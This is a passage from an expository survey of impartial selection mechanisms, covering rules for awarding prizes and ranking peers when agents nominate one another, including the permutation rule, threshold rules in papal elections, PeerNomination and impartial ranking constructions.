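When everyone nominates exactly one other agent, the permutation rule never picks someone without nominations. If we follow the nominations from person to person, we eventually go round in a circle, and in any order, someone in that circle comes after the person who nominated her. Because the rule never picks someone without nominations, Holzman and Moulin's theorem implies that an agent whom everyone else nominates must sometimes lose. Under the permutation rule, she loses only if she comes first, which has probability $1/n$.

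In *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, Cembrano and colleagues prove that the permutation rule's ratio is exactly $2/3$ in this setting. To see why it is no higher, suppose Ana has two nominations in a large group in which nearly everyone else has one. Many of the others come after their nominator in the order, so they have a count of one. If only one of Ana's supporters comes before her, she also has a count of one, and someone later with the same count will probably replace her as the leader. Her chance of winning is therefore close to $1/3$, the probability that she comes after both supporters. The winner's expected number of nominations is about $2 \cdot \frac13 + 1 \cdot \frac23 = \frac43$, or two thirds of Ana's.

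Cembrano and colleagues then raise the guarantee to $2105/3147$, or about 0.669, by combining the permutation rule with a rule that favours the leader and sometimes the runner-up. They also show that no impartial rule can guarantee more than $76/105$, or about 0.724, in groups of every size. This limit comes from groups of seven, and the known limit for large groups is close to $3/4$. In October 2025, Cembrano and colleagues still cited 0.669 as the best guarantee.

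Even the permutation rule does better when the most popular agent has more nominations. If $\Delta$ is even, its ratio is

$$\frac{3\Delta + 2}{4\Delta + 4},$$

and if $\Delta$ is odd and at least three, it is the ratio for $\Delta - 1$. This rises towards $3/4$ but never reaches it, because there may be many rivals with half as many nominations as the leader. If she has only half of her supporters before her, one of these rivals can overtake her.

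The *slicing rule*, which Bousquet and colleagues proposed in 2014, overcomes this limit. Its ratio approaches one as the most popular agent's number of nominations grows, so the low ratios above are mainly a problem when even that agent has few nominations.

### Drawing one ballot

In the earlier lottery, the person named on one randomly drawn ballot wins. Economists call this *uniform random dictatorship*. An agent with $s$ nominations wins with probability $s/n$. Mackenzie's *Symmetry and impartial lotteries* was the first paper to characterise it by its properties.

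One characterisation of uniform random dictatorship builds on the previous section's argument about anonymous ballots. Suppose three or more agents each nominate one other agent, and each agent's chance of winning depends only on how many nominations everyone gets. Then uniform random dictatorship is the only impartial lottery under which an agent with no nominations never wins.

1. By the earlier argument, an agent's chance depends only on her own number of nominations.
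2. Move one nomination from Ana to Ben. Nobody else's chance changes, so Ben gains exactly what Ana loses. Comparing all such moves shows that each extra nomination adds the same amount $c$ to anyone's chance, however many she already has.
3. An agent with no nominations has no chance, so one with $s$ nominations has a chance of $cs$. The chances add up to one and there are $n$ nominations, so $c = 1/n$.

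Without the condition on agents who have no nominations, an agent's chance could also include a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the ballots.

The result depends on the ban on self-nomination, which gives each agent a different set of permitted ballots. Niemeyer and Preusser instead assume that all agents can send the same reports, and that no agent's chance of winning changes when two others swap reports. Under these assumptions, an impartial rule that always awards the prize must ignore every report.

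Drawing one ballot works well in small groups. With five agents, the ratio is 0.7, which is better than the permutation rule's general guarantee. The method works badly in large groups because most ballots may name people with little support. If one of 100 agents has ten nominations and 90 others have one each, the expected count is $(10 \cdot 10 + 90 \cdot 1)/100 = 1.9$, or 19 percent of the highest count.

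### Bounding the gap in votes

A ratio treats the choice of someone with no nominations over someone with one as a complete failure, even in a group of a thousand. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, propose to bound the gap between the highest count and the winner's expected count instead:

$$\Delta(m) - \sum_i f_i(m)\, s_i(m) \le a(n).$$

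If $a(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$, the rule comes close to the best choice whenever a fixed fraction of a large group supports the leader.

For single nominations, Caragiannis and colleagues use a random sample to choose finalists.

1. Draw an agent at random $k$ times, allowing repeats. The agents drawn form the sample.
2. Everyone outside the sample whom a sample member nominated is a finalist.
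3. The finalist with the most nominations from people who aren't finalists wins. If there are no finalists, no one wins.

The rule is impartial because agents in the sample can't win, agents outside it can't affect who the finalists are, and a finalist's own ballot doesn't count in the final.

There are at most $k$ finalists, and leaving out their ballots costs the most popular agent at most $k$ nominations. If she is a finalist, the winner is therefore at most $k$ nominations behind her. A small sample may fail to include any of her supporters, while a larger one means leaving out more ballots. Caragiannis and colleagues balance the two and show that the expected gap is at most

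$$2(k-1) + \frac{n+1}{k+1},$$

which is of order $\sqrt n$ for a suitable $k$. With 1,000 agents and $k = 21$, the gap is at most 86 nominations.

When agents may nominate any number of others, Caragiannis and colleagues let the sampled agents choose the winner directly from those outside the sample, which gives a gap of order $n^{2/3} \ln^{1/3} n$. They calculate that the slicing rule, which its inventors had not tried to optimise, guarantees a gap of order $n^{8/9}$.

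With single nominations, a rule can achieve a gap of order $\sqrt n$ without a lottery. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* presents such a rule, which uses two thresholds. The rule first deletes the ballot of the agent with the most nominations, then updates the counts and continues until it has deleted the ballots of everyone whose remaining count reaches the lower threshold. The agent with the most remaining nominations wins if her count reaches the higher threshold. Otherwise, no one wins.

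The rule has thus deleted the ballot of anyone who could win. That ballot might still affect the result if, before its deletion, it helped decide which ballots the rule deletes later. The proof shows that suitable thresholds prevent this.

The gap under this rule is at most $\sqrt{8n}$, or 89 nominations with 1,000 agents, if we count the winner's nominations as zero when no one wins. Majority with default guarantees a gap of at most $n/2$, which is 500 nominations in the same group. Its guarantee is better with fewer than 32 agents. It also always awards the prize.

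Without a lottery, the guarantee gets weaker as agents cast more nominations. If each may cast about $n^\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between zero and one, the two-threshold rule keeps the gap to order $n^{(1+\kappa)/2}$. With no limit on nominations, the best possible guarantee is the trivial $n-1$, which an organiser can achieve by never awarding the prize. If everyone must nominate someone, the best possible guarantee is $n-2$, which an organiser can achieve by letting one fixed agent choose the winner. Lotteries therefore make a large difference when ballots are unrestricted.

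### Using a prediction

Before the vote, an organiser may have a prediction of who will get the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert or a language model that takes no part in the vote. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano and colleagues study how much such a prediction can help. They measure a rule by its *consistency*, which is its ratio when the prediction is right, and its *robustness*, which is the ratio it guarantees even when the prediction is wrong.

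With single nominations, the permutation rule can use a prediction by placing the predicted agent last and the others in random order. All the nominations for the predicted agent then come from earlier agents, so they all count. If she is the most popular, the winner must have at least as many nominations as she does, so the consistency is one. The robustness is $1/2$, lower than the usual $2/3$, because the rule never counts the predicted agent's ballot, which may be one of only a few nominations for the most popular agent. This loss shrinks as the highest number of nominations grows.

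| Highest count | Ratio with a fully random order | Ratio with a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Cembrano and colleagues prove that, with single nominations, consistency and robustness add up to at most $3/2$, so no rule with full consistency can have a robustness above $1/2$. An organiser who trusts the prediction less can toss a coin between this rule and the ordinary permutation rule, which gives a consistency of $5/6$ and a robustness of $7/12$.

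If agents may nominate any number of others or abstain, consistency and robustness can't add up to more than one, so a rule that always makes the best choice when the prediction is right guarantees nothing when it is wrong. Cembrano and colleagues achieve every trade-off up to this limit by giving each agent a random position between 0 and 1 and the predicted agent a fixed position $\rho$ of at least $1/2$. On average, a fraction $\rho$ of the predicted agent's supporters come before her, so the consistency is $\rho$. When the prediction is wrong, the worst case is that the true favourite's only nomination comes from the predicted agent. That nomination counts only if the favourite's position is above $\rho$, so the robustness is $1-\rho$.

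An organiser could reach the same numbers by sometimes giving the predicted agent the prize outright and otherwise using the permutation rule. But then an agent whom everyone else nominates could lose to the predicted agent with substantial probability even in a large group, whereas with the fixed position she almost always wins.

The approach also works for up to $k$ winners, whose total nominations we compare with those of the $k$ most popular agents. For two winners, a rule without a lottery can have a consistency of one and a robustness of $1/2$, the highest possible for such a rule. For three or more, the known guarantee for such rules is a consistency of one and a robustness of $1/k$.

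With a lottery, Cembrano and colleagues divide the agents into $k$ groups, each with one predicted agent at position $\rho$. They choose one winner from each group with the permutation rule and count all nominations from other groups. The consistency and robustness are

$$1 - \frac{1-\rho}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k+1-2\rho}{k+1}\,\Bigl[\,1 - \bigl(1 - \tfrac1k\bigr)^k\,\Bigr].$$

For ten winners and $\rho = 1/2$, the rule guarantees 95 percent when the prediction is right and 59 percent whatever the prediction. The comparable rule without predictions guarantees 62 percent, so the organiser gives up 3 percentage points of the worst-case guarantee to gain 33 when the prediction is right.

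### When opinions carry information

If a planner wants to give the prize to the agent who would make the best use of it, the number of nominations is only a proxy. Niemeyer and Preusser assume that each agent has a value as a winner and that the agents' reports carry information about these values. They judge a rule by the winner's expected value, given the planner's beliefs, rather than by its worst case.

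The jury mechanisms can do very well under this criterion if they give the prize to the candidate with the highest expected value given the jurors' reports. With three agents, no impartial rule that always awards the prize does better than the best jury mechanism, in which at most one agent chooses between the other two.

Juries are also nearly optimal in large groups if any two agents have the same sources of information about a third. Suppose the value of each person's project depends partly on something everyone has observed and partly on something only that person knows. If these private facts are unrelated, Ana's private fact doesn't help in judging the other projects, and an impartial rule can't use it to decide whether she wins. Only the common observation is useful, and one extra person serving as a juror can report it. More generally, Niemeyer and Preusser show that under this condition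 on sources, a jury mechanism with $2n$ agents does at least as well as any impartial rule with $n$.

The two-group rule is also a jury mechanism once the coin tosses have assigned the roles, yet its ratio is only $1/4$, because the ratio must hold even when a single person has the only useful opinion. If many people are equally well informed, a planner loses little by ignoring the candidates' reports.

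With four or more agents, a jury may not be optimal, and the best rule may need a lottery even after everyone has reported. Suppose seven profiles form a ring in which neighbouring profiles differ in only one agent's report. That agent must have the same chance of winning at both. If the planner wants the winner at each profile to be one of the two agents whose reports link it to its neighbours, a rule without a lottery can arrange this for only three pairs of neighbouring profiles, which leaves one profile out. A lottery can cover all seven by giving each of the two agents half a chance.

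Niemeyer and Preusser (2026), in *Optimal allocation with peer information*, prove that finding the exact optimum is computationally hard and that optimal rules are too complex to use. They propose a simpler rule that lets everyone be both a judge and a candidate.

1. Estimate each agent's value from the other agents' reports, and rank the agents by these estimates.
2. Draw one of the top places at random, for example one of the top ten.
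3. Check whether the agent in that place would still be in the top ten whatever she had reported about the others. If so, she wins. Otherwise, the planner keeps the prize.

The check in step 3 makes the rule impartial because it considers every report an agent could send, not just the one she sent. The planner seldom has to keep the prize if no single report can change many agents' ranks. That condition is plausible for a funding agency whose applicants can each judge only a few others in their own subfield. In a small department where everyone knows everyone, one report may affect the whole ranking, so the planner may often have to keep the prize.

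## Letting the number of winners vary

An impartial rule that always gives exactly one prize can't guarantee that a sole leader wins. Suppose Ana and Dan have two nominations each, including one from each other, and nobody else has more than one. If Ana nominated someone without any votes instead, she would be the sole leader, and the guarantee would give her a prize. Her own nomination can't affect whether she wins, so she must also win at the tie. The same is true of Dan, so the rule would have to give two prizes.

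The organiser can award a second prize, or she can require the winner to lead by a certain margin and award no prize if nobody does. Many real awards have this flexibility. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, give the example of the Fields Medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years.

### An extra prize for the runner-up

Tamura and Ohseto propose a rule they call *plurality with runners-up*. Everyone with the highest number of nominations wins. If only one person has that number, anyone who nominated the leader and is exactly one nomination behind also wins.

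Tamura (2015), in *Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, restates the rule so that its impartiality is easy to see. An agent wins if she has the most nominations, alone or tied, when we leave out her own ballot. A runner-up one vote behind the leader therefore wins if she nominated the leader, because leaving out her ballot leaves the two tied.

With four or more agents, the rule satisfies both positive and negative unanimity, which no impartial rule with a single winner can do. An agent whom everyone else nominates has at least three votes while nobody else has more than one, so she is the only winner. If an agent has no nominations, the others share all the votes, so one of them has at least two. She is then at least two votes behind the leader and cannot win.

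With three agents, no impartial rule can always select at least one winner and also make anyone nominated by both others the only winner. Suppose Ana nominates Ben, Ben nominates Cleo and Cleo nominates Ana. If Ana switched to Cleo, Cleo would have both possible votes and would be the only winner. Ana would then lose, and since her own vote can't affect whether she wins, she must also lose before she switches. The same argument applies to Ben and Cleo, so no one wins.

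With five agents in a circle, everyone has one nomination and everyone wins. The table shows what happens if Ana changes her vote.

| | Votes if Ana nominates Ben | Result | Votes if Ana nominates Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (nominated by Eva) | 1 | Wins | 1 | Wins |
| Ben | 1 | Wins | 0 | Loses |
| Cleo (nominated by Ben) | 1 | Wins | 2 | Wins |
| Dan (nominated by Cleo) | 1 | Wins | 1 | Loses |
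| Eva (nominated by Dan) | 1 | Wins | 1 | Loses |

Ana, Dan and Eva are all one vote behind Cleo, but only Ana nominated her. Ana wins whether or not she switches her nomination, as impartiality requires. However, switching cuts the number of winners from five to two, which she may prefer if the prize is worth more when fewer people have it.

Tamura (2016) shows in *Essays in Mechanism Design* that no other rule can avoid this problem and keep both unanimity conditions. Suppose the winners divided one prize equally and no agent's ballot could affect her own share. Treating the shares as chances of winning would then give an impartial lottery that satisfies both conditions, which Holzman and Moulin's theorem rules out. Plurality with runners-up is therefore better suited to honours that cost little to duplicate, such as job titles, than to a fixed sum of money.

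### Why there can't be fewer winners

A rule that gives everyone a prize is impartial too, so the number of winners matters. Tamura looks for rules with as few winners as possible among those that always have a winner and meet three further conditions:

- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents changes only the names of the winners.
- *Anonymity*: if two agents swap their nominations, no third agent's result changes. This is weaker than anonymous ballots.
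- *Monotonicity*: if each member of a group of winners gains a vote from someone who had nominated none of them, they all still win.

His theorem, published in 2016, states that plurality with runners-up is the only minimal impartial rule that meets these conditions. At every profile, any other impartial rule that meets them gives prizes to everyone who wins under plurality with runners-up, and sometimes to more people.

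1. Suppose everyone has one nomination and Ana loses. By anonymity, we can swap the other agents' ballots until the nominations form a single circle, and Ana still loses. Everyone in a circle is in the same position, so by symmetry everyone loses. But the rule must have a winner, so in fact everyone wins when all have one nomination.
2. Now suppose the leaders have two or more votes. Take one vote from each and give it to someone who has none. The same people still lead, with one vote fewer. If they win there, monotonicity ensures that they also win when they get their votes back. Repeating this step leads back to step 1, so leaders always win.
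3. Consider a runner-up who is one vote behind a sole leader and nominated that leader. If she nominated someone without votes instead, she would tie for the lead and win by step 2. By impartiality, she already wins.

If a group gives up symmetry, it can limit the number of winners to two. The organiser breaks ties by a fixed order, and an agent wins if she comes first when her own ballot is left out. A winner must have nominated everyone who finishes above her on the full count. If each agent nominates one person, at most one person can finish above a winner, so there are at most two winners. In the circle of five with an alphabetical order, Ana alone wins. Olckers and Walsh point out that this rule favours people early in the order.

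*Optimal Impartial Correspondences* extends this version to groups in which each agent may nominate up to $d$ others. By the same argument, there are at most $d+1$ winners, and each is within one vote of the top score. The circle shows why an impartial rule that always has a winner cannot select only top scorers. Someone in the circle must win, say Ana. If she switches her vote to Cleo, Cleo becomes the only top scorer, so Ana would have to lose because of her own vote.

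If agents may nominate any number of others, a limit of $k$ winners means accepting less popular ones. The paper's rule ignores some nominations in advance, and no winner is more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-2}{k-1} \right\rfloor + 1$$

votes behind the leader. In a group of 100, this is 11 votes with up to ten winners and three votes with up to 50. The paper leaves open whether another rule could do better.

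### Secret ballots are still a problem

To apply plurality with runners-up, an organiser has to know whom each runner-up nominated. Tamura and Ohseto find that extra prizes make anonymous ballots possible, but only with a serious drawback. For example, giving a prize to everyone with at least one nomination is impartial and requires only the vote counts, but it rewards people with a single vote even when everyone else nominates the same candidate.

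With four or more agents, no impartial rule with anonymous ballots can guarantee that an agent whom everyone else nominates will be the only winner. The proof for four agents uses Dan's outcome under three lists of vote counts.

| Ana's votes | Ben's votes | Cleo's votes | Dan's votes | Why Dan loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Everyone else nominates Ana |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dan moves his own vote from Ana to Cleo |
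| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dan moves his own vote from Ana to Ben |

With anonymous ballots, Dan loses at every profile with the counts in the second row, including those in which he nominates Ana. The third row can therefore start from one of these profiles, although Dan seems to use the same vote twice. The argument works for all four agents, so nobody wins when everyone has one vote, which contradicts the requirement that the rule have a winner.

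### A threshold, and the election of popes

An organiser who may withhold the prize can keep the ballots secret. Under a *threshold rule*, an agent wins if at least $t$ others nominate her, where $t$ is a fixed number greater than half the group. If no agent reaches $t$ nominations, nobody wins. This rule is majority with default, but with no default agent, and it is impartial for the same reason.

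According to Olckers and Walsh, Mackenzie proved in 2020 that threshold rules are the only impartial rules without a lottery that have anonymous ballots, are monotonic, satisfy positive unanimity and treat all candidates alike. A group that wants all these properties can therefore choose only the threshold.

Papal elections prompted this work. The cardinals elect a pope by secret ballot, in practice from among themselves, and a candidate needs two thirds of the votes. Between 1621 and 1945 no cardinal could vote for himself, so each round followed a threshold rule. Each cardinal signed his ballot and folded it to hide his name. If someone got exactly the number of votes he needed, the signatures showed whether he had voted for himself.

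In 1945, Pius XII removed the signature from the ballot, which made the ban on self-votes impossible to enforce. He also raised the threshold by one vote, so that a winner would have two thirds of the votes even without his own. Later popes reversed this change, restored it and reversed it again. Neither threshold makes the vote impartial when cardinals can vote for themselves, because a candidate who is one vote short can supply that vote.

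When cardinals can vote for themselves, any secret ballot could be a given cardinal's own, so the earlier argument about anonymous ballots applies even to rules that may elect no one. Counting the same ballots another way wouldn't help, because the only impartial rules are constant.

Restoring the ban would make each round impartial, but not the whole election. If nobody reaches the threshold, the cardinals vote again, so a cardinal may withhold his vote from a strong rival in the hope of winning a later round. A conclave can take many rounds, though the one in May 2025 elected Leo XIV in four. *When cardinals strategize* (2025) describes it as one of the fastest in nearly two centuries.

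The threshold rule also depends on single nominations. If each voter could nominate any number of people, more than one might pass the threshold. Being allowed to leave the prize unawarded then helps little, because no impartial rule without a lottery guarantees a smaller gap in votes than never awarding it (see the previous section).

### Two winners from one order

An organiser with several identical prizes can leave some unawarded. *Impartial Selection and the Power of up to Two Choices* (Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm, 2017) adapts the permutation rule to two prizes. The new rule goes through the agents in one order and then in reverse, selecting a winner each time. If the same agent wins both times, the second prize is not awarded.

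No agent has more nominations from agents before them than the forward winner does, or more from agents after them than the backward winner does. Every nomination for the most popular agent comes from one side or the other, so the winners together have at least as many nominations as she does, and therefore at least half as many as the two most popular agents combined. This guarantee of $1/2$ holds for any fixed order, and no rule without a lottery can improve on it. If the rule always had to award both prizes, the best guarantee without a lottery would be zero.

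A random order raises the guarantee to $2/3$. To see why it is no higher, suppose Ana nominates Ben and Cleo and nobody else nominates anyone. If Ana comes between them in the order, which happens a third of the time, each wins in one direction. Otherwise, only one of them wins, and any other winner has no nominations. The winners therefore have a total of $\frac13 \cdot 2 + \frac23 \cdot 1 = \frac43$ nominations on average, which is $2/3$ of the possible two.

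Olckers and Walsh compare this with a guarantee of $7/12$ for rules that must always select two winners. Allowing a prize to go unawarded thus raises the guarantee by about eight percentage points. In October 2025, Cembrano and colleagues still cited $2/3$ as the best known guarantee for up to two winners and $3/4$ as the upper limit.

### Choosing about k from many

Funding agencies and conferences select many applicants, and each reviewer can read only a few applications. *Impartial Peer Review* (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea of rewarding runners-up to this setting. Suppose each agent scores $d$ others and there are $k$ prizes. The candidates are the top $k$ agents and anyone else who could have reached the top $k$ by changing her own scores. At most $d$ agents outside the top $k$ qualify, because each would have to overtake enough of the applicants she reviewed.

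If $p$ people join the top $k$, picking $k$ winners at random gives each candidate a chance of $k/(k+p)$. But an agent's scores can affect $p$, and therefore her own chance. The organiser can remove this effect by holding the draw only with probability $(k+p)/(k+d)$ and otherwise selecting nobody:

$$\frac{k+p}{k+d} \cdot \frac{k}{k+p} = \frac{k}{k+d}.$$

With 30 prizes and nine reviews each, every candidate has a 77 percent chance of winning. But if nobody outside the top 30 could have won, there is a 23 percent chance that no one wins, a risk few funding agencies would accept.

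Exact Dollar Partition, a rule by Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), always selects exactly $k$ winners. It divides the agents at random into groups, and each agent grades only people outside her own group. The rule uses these grades to set each group's quota of winners, because fixed quotas would exclude some strong members of a group that had many.

Each agent in effect has one dollar to divide among people outside her group, in proportion to her grades. Suppose twelve people in three groups compete for four prizes, and the groups receive five, four and three dollars. Dividing the prizes in proportion to these amounts would give the groups $1\frac23$, $1\frac13$ and 1 winners. Each group therefore gets one winner for certain, and a lottery gives the fourth prize to the first group with probability $2/3$ and to the second with probability $1/3$. Within each group, the members with the best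 grades from outsiders win. An agent can't affect how much her own group receives or where she ranks in the group.

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) avoids using groups by letting the number of winners vary around $k$. Each of $n$ agents reviews $m$ others and is reviewed by $m$ others.

1. If $k$ of the $n$ agents should win, a reviewer should find about $km/n$ winners among the $m$ people she reviews. This is her quota of nominations.
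2. She ranks these people, and the top ones up to the quota count as her nominees. If the quota is not a whole number, the next person counts with a probability equal to the fraction.
3. An agent wins if at least half of her reviewers nominate her.

With 130 agents, 30 prizes and nine reviews per agent, the quota is about 2.08. Each reviewer therefore nominates her top two choices, and also nominates her third 8 percent of the time. An agent needs nominations from five of her nine reviewers to win. Like the threshold rule, this rule is impartial because an agent's reviews affect neither the nominations she receives nor the number she needs.

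If all reviewers rank accurately, this example produces slightly more than 27 winners on average. Adding 0.13 to the quota brings the average close to 30. The organiser has to make this correction in advance, because if she raised the quota after seeing too few winners, an agent could gain by ranking others low enough to make them lose.

The number of winners can still be far from the target when reviewers disagree. Mattei and colleagues give an example with three agents and one prize, in which each agent reviews the other two and the agents' first choices form a circle. The quota is $2/3$, so each agent wins independently with probability $2/3$. All three win 30 percent of the time, and nobody wins 4 percent of the time.

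PeerNomination was tested in simulations with 120 agents, 15 to 35 prizes and five to eleven reviews per agent. Each simulated reviewer ranked others honestly but with random errors around a true order. Accuracy was measured by how many of the true top $k$ agents won, where $k$ is the number of prizes, averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting. PeerNomination selected more of them than Exact Dollar Partition with four groups in most settings, but not with only five reviews each. With nine reviews each, its accuracy was close to that of the Borda count, which adds up points for rank and is not impartial.

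PeerNomination selected slightly too many winners, usually by less than one on average, which could explain some of its advantage. But it still generally did better when Exact Dollar Partition was allowed to select the same number in every run. The results don't cover dishonest reviewers, and the quota correction in the simulations was chosen using the size of the group and the number of reviews. Still, an organiser who can accept one or two extra winners probably does better with PeerNomination, provided each application gets more than a few reviews.

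### Scores instead of nominations

Both methods above use lotteries. Without a lottery, the two-way permutation rule also applies to three or more prizes, but it selects only one or two winners, so it guarantees just $1/k$ of the best possible total. The known upper limit is $(k-1)/k$. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) narrows this gap for large $k$. Its rule was also the first without a lottery to have a guarantee when agents give one another scores of any size.

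The rule uses overlapping contests. Suppose nine people compete for up to six prizes, and the organiser arranges them in a square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Row 2 | Dan | Eva | Finn |
| Row 3 | Gita | Hana | Ivan |

Each row and each column is a contest with one winner. A score doesn't count in a contest where the person who gave it is a candidate, so Ana's score for Ben doesn't count in row 1, but it counts in column 2. If a score could count in both of a candidate's contests, it counts in only one. One person can win both a row and a column, so there are between three and six winners.

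This rule guarantees a third of the highest total score of any six people. The nine people can be divided into three sets, such as Ana, Eva and Ivan, in which no two members share a row or column. One of these sets has at least a third of the top six people's total. Its members compete in six different contests, and the winner of each contest has at least as high a counted score there as the member does. Since every score counts once, the winners' total is at least as high as the set's.

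Each contest has about $2n/k$ candidates, and the guarantee is about $k/(2n)$, as long as $k$ is at least $2\sqrt n$. With 100 people and up to 50 prizes, the guarantee is 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the two-way permutation rule.

### Limits on who can win together

Some selection problems have constraints beyond the number of prizes. A conference may have limited space in each track, and an observatory has limited hours to allocate among proposals of different lengths. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, consider any constraint under which a permitted set of winners stays permitted when a winner is removed. The lottery that divides agents into voters and candidates still guarantees a quarter of the best permitted total.

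Better guarantees are possible when each agent scores at most one other. For conference tracks, the rule finds a best permitted set of papers, then adds any paper whose author could have got it into the set by changing their own scores. A lottery over permitted sets then accepts each of these papers with probability one half. This guarantees half the best total score, the most any impartial rule can guarantee here. For telescope time, a similar lottery guarantees a third of the best total.

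If every proposal needs only a small part of the available time, the observatory can do much better without a lottery. Suppose it has 1,000 hours, no proposal needs more than ten, and each astronomer scores up to seven others. The rule ranks the proposals by score per hour and plans for only 930 hours. The remaining 70 are enough for up to seven astronomers who could have got in by changing their own scores. With $C$ hours in total, a longest proposal of $s_{\max}$ hours and $d$ scores per astronomer, the rule guarantees at least

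$$1 - \frac{s_{\max}}{C}(d+1)$$

of the best total score, which is 92 percent in this example.

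## Ranking and grading peers

A ranking rule is impartial if no agent's report affects her own position. Any such rule also gives an impartial way to award a single prize, which is to give it to the agent ranked first, because exactly one agent is ranked first and nobody's report affects whether it is her. The same is true of every other place. With $n$ agents, the rule in effect awards $n$ different prizes at once and must give each agent exactly one.

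This makes ranking harder than awarding a single prize. The rule has to determine each person's place without using that person's report. These calculations use different information, yet they must never give two people the same place. If Ana's report moves Ben from second to third, whoever was third has to move as well, and that person can't be Ana because her report can't affect her own place.

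Kato and Ohseto's argument about three agents applies to first place, so under an impartial ranking rule at least one of the three can never come first. *Impartial ranking of peers* (Holzman and Moulin, 2011) gives the full result: an impartial ranking rule for three agents either is constant or fixes one agent's place and lets her order the other two.

To see why, suppose first place varies. By the three-agent result for prizes, one agent, say Ana, chooses whether Ben or Cleo comes first. Now suppose Ana's own place varies between second and third. Second place then varies too, so by the same result one agent chooses which of the other two comes second. That agent can't be Ana, because she is sometimes second. If it were Ben, Ana could put Cleo first while Ben put Cleo second, which is impossible. The same argument excludes Cleo, so Ana's place is fixed.

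### Four agents with two messages each

Four agents are enough, as a rule that Moulin presented in 2010 shows. Each agent sends the message 0 or 1, and a table gives the ranking. The table lists each ranking from first place to last, with A, B, C and D standing for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan.

| Ana and Ben send | Cleo 0, Dan 0 | Cleo 0, Dan 1 | Cleo 1, Dan 0 | Cleo 1, Dan 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | ABCD | ACBD | BACD | BCAD |
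| 0 and 1 | DBAC | DCBA | BADC | BCDA |
| 1 and 0 | ADCB | ADBC | DACB | DBAC |
| 1 and 1 | CDAB | CDBA | CADB | CBDA |

If everyone sends 0, the ranking is Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan. If Ben alone switches to 1, it becomes Dan, Ben, Ana, Cleo. Ben stays second, but the other three all move. In every cell, a switch by any one agent rearranges only the others. Each agent takes each place in exactly four of the 16 cells, so the rule treats them fairly evenly. However, it can produce only 15 of the 24 possible rankings, and Holzman and Moulin concede that the messages have no clear meaning.

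The table also works for larger groups. Suppose eight people form four pairs.

1. Each pair jointly sends 0 or 1, and the table ranks the pairs. The top pair gets the first two places, the next pair gets third and fourth, and so on.
2. For each pair, the other six people decide which member gets the higher of its two places.

A pair's message doesn't affect which places the pair gets, and neither member has a say in the second step, so the rule is impartial. Anyone can get any place, but pairs always stay together, so the rule can produce at most $15 \cdot 2^4 = 240$ of the 40,320 rankings of eight people. Holzman and Moulin note that the procedure can be adapted to any group of four or more.

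### Using rankings as reports

A group would normally want its members to report opinions, not abstract signals. Cembrano and colleagues prove that when each agent reports a ranking of the whole group and there are at least four agents, an impartial rule can let every agent reach every place and also be monotonic, here meaning that moving an agent up in someone's report never lowers her final place.

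The construction for five or more agents starts from a fixed default order. From each report, it uses only whether the agent placed a certain colleague above herself. The result is always the default order with some pairs of agents swapped. For each possible swap, one of the two possible answers from each agent outside the pair counts as a veto, and the pair swaps only if nobody vetoes.

The rule is impartial because neither member of a pair has a say in whether they trade places. The difficulty is arranging the vetoes so that nobody has to trade with two people at once. For any two exchanges that share a person, there must be someone outside both whose yes vetoes one and whose no vetoes the other, so that at least one always fails. Monotonicity fixes some of the vetoes in advance. For 11 or more agents, Cembrano and colleagues choose most vetoes at random and show that this succeeds with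 positive probability, which proves that a suitable arrangement exists. They give explicit arrangements for five to ten agents.

In their example with six agents, the default order is Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva, Finn, and each agent compares herself with the next one in the order. Suppose Cleo, Dan and Eva each place the next agent above themselves, while Ana, Ben and Finn don't. Ana then trades places with Dan, and Cleo with Eva:

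- Dan, Ben, Eva, Ana, Cleo, Finn.

If Ben now places Cleo above himself, he vetoes both exchanges and the default order returns. Ben is second either way. Cleo rises from fifth to third, as monotonicity requires. But Dan falls from first to fourth, even though Ben was not asked about Dan.

In large groups, this construction hardly uses the reports. Each possible exchange happens for only one of the $2^{n-2}$ combinations of answers from the agents outside the pair. With ten agents there are 45 possible exchanges, each with a chance of $1/256$ if all combinations are equally likely, so the default order stands at least 82 percent of the time. The theorem shows that the conditions are compatible, but the construction is not a practical way for a group of ten to rank itself.

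### Carrying out an agreed ranking

If every agent submits the same ranking, the rule should probably return it. The rule just described often fails to do so, since it can only swap pairs. Holzman and Moulin found an impartial rule that meets this requirement for six or more agents. Cembrano and colleagues extended the result to five and showed by computer search that no such rule exists for four.

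Both rules make three agents leaders. In Holzman and Moulin's version, each leader has her own list of sets of places. With six agents, every set contains three places, and no set is on more than one list. Suppose the leaders are Ana, Ben and Cleo, arranged in a circle. Each leader's report selects a set that contains the place she gives the next leader but not the place she gives the other one.

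| Leader | Her report on the other two | Her set |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben second, Cleo third | 1, 2, 6 |
| Ben | Cleo third, Ana first | 3, 4, 6 |
| Cleo | Ana first, Ben second | 1, 4, 6 |

Ana's place must be in Cleo's set but not in Ben's, which leaves only first. Ben's must be in Ana's set but not in Cleo's, so he comes second. Cleo's must be in Ben's set but not in Ana's, which leaves third and fourth. Ana and Ben agree on third, so Cleo comes third.

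No leader's report affects her own place. Two leaders can't get the same place. For example, Ben's place is always in Ana's set, and Cleo's never is. A place is always available, because if two different sets have the same size, neither can contain the other. The three leaders then choose a fourth agent and give her a place, these four do the same for a fifth, and so on.

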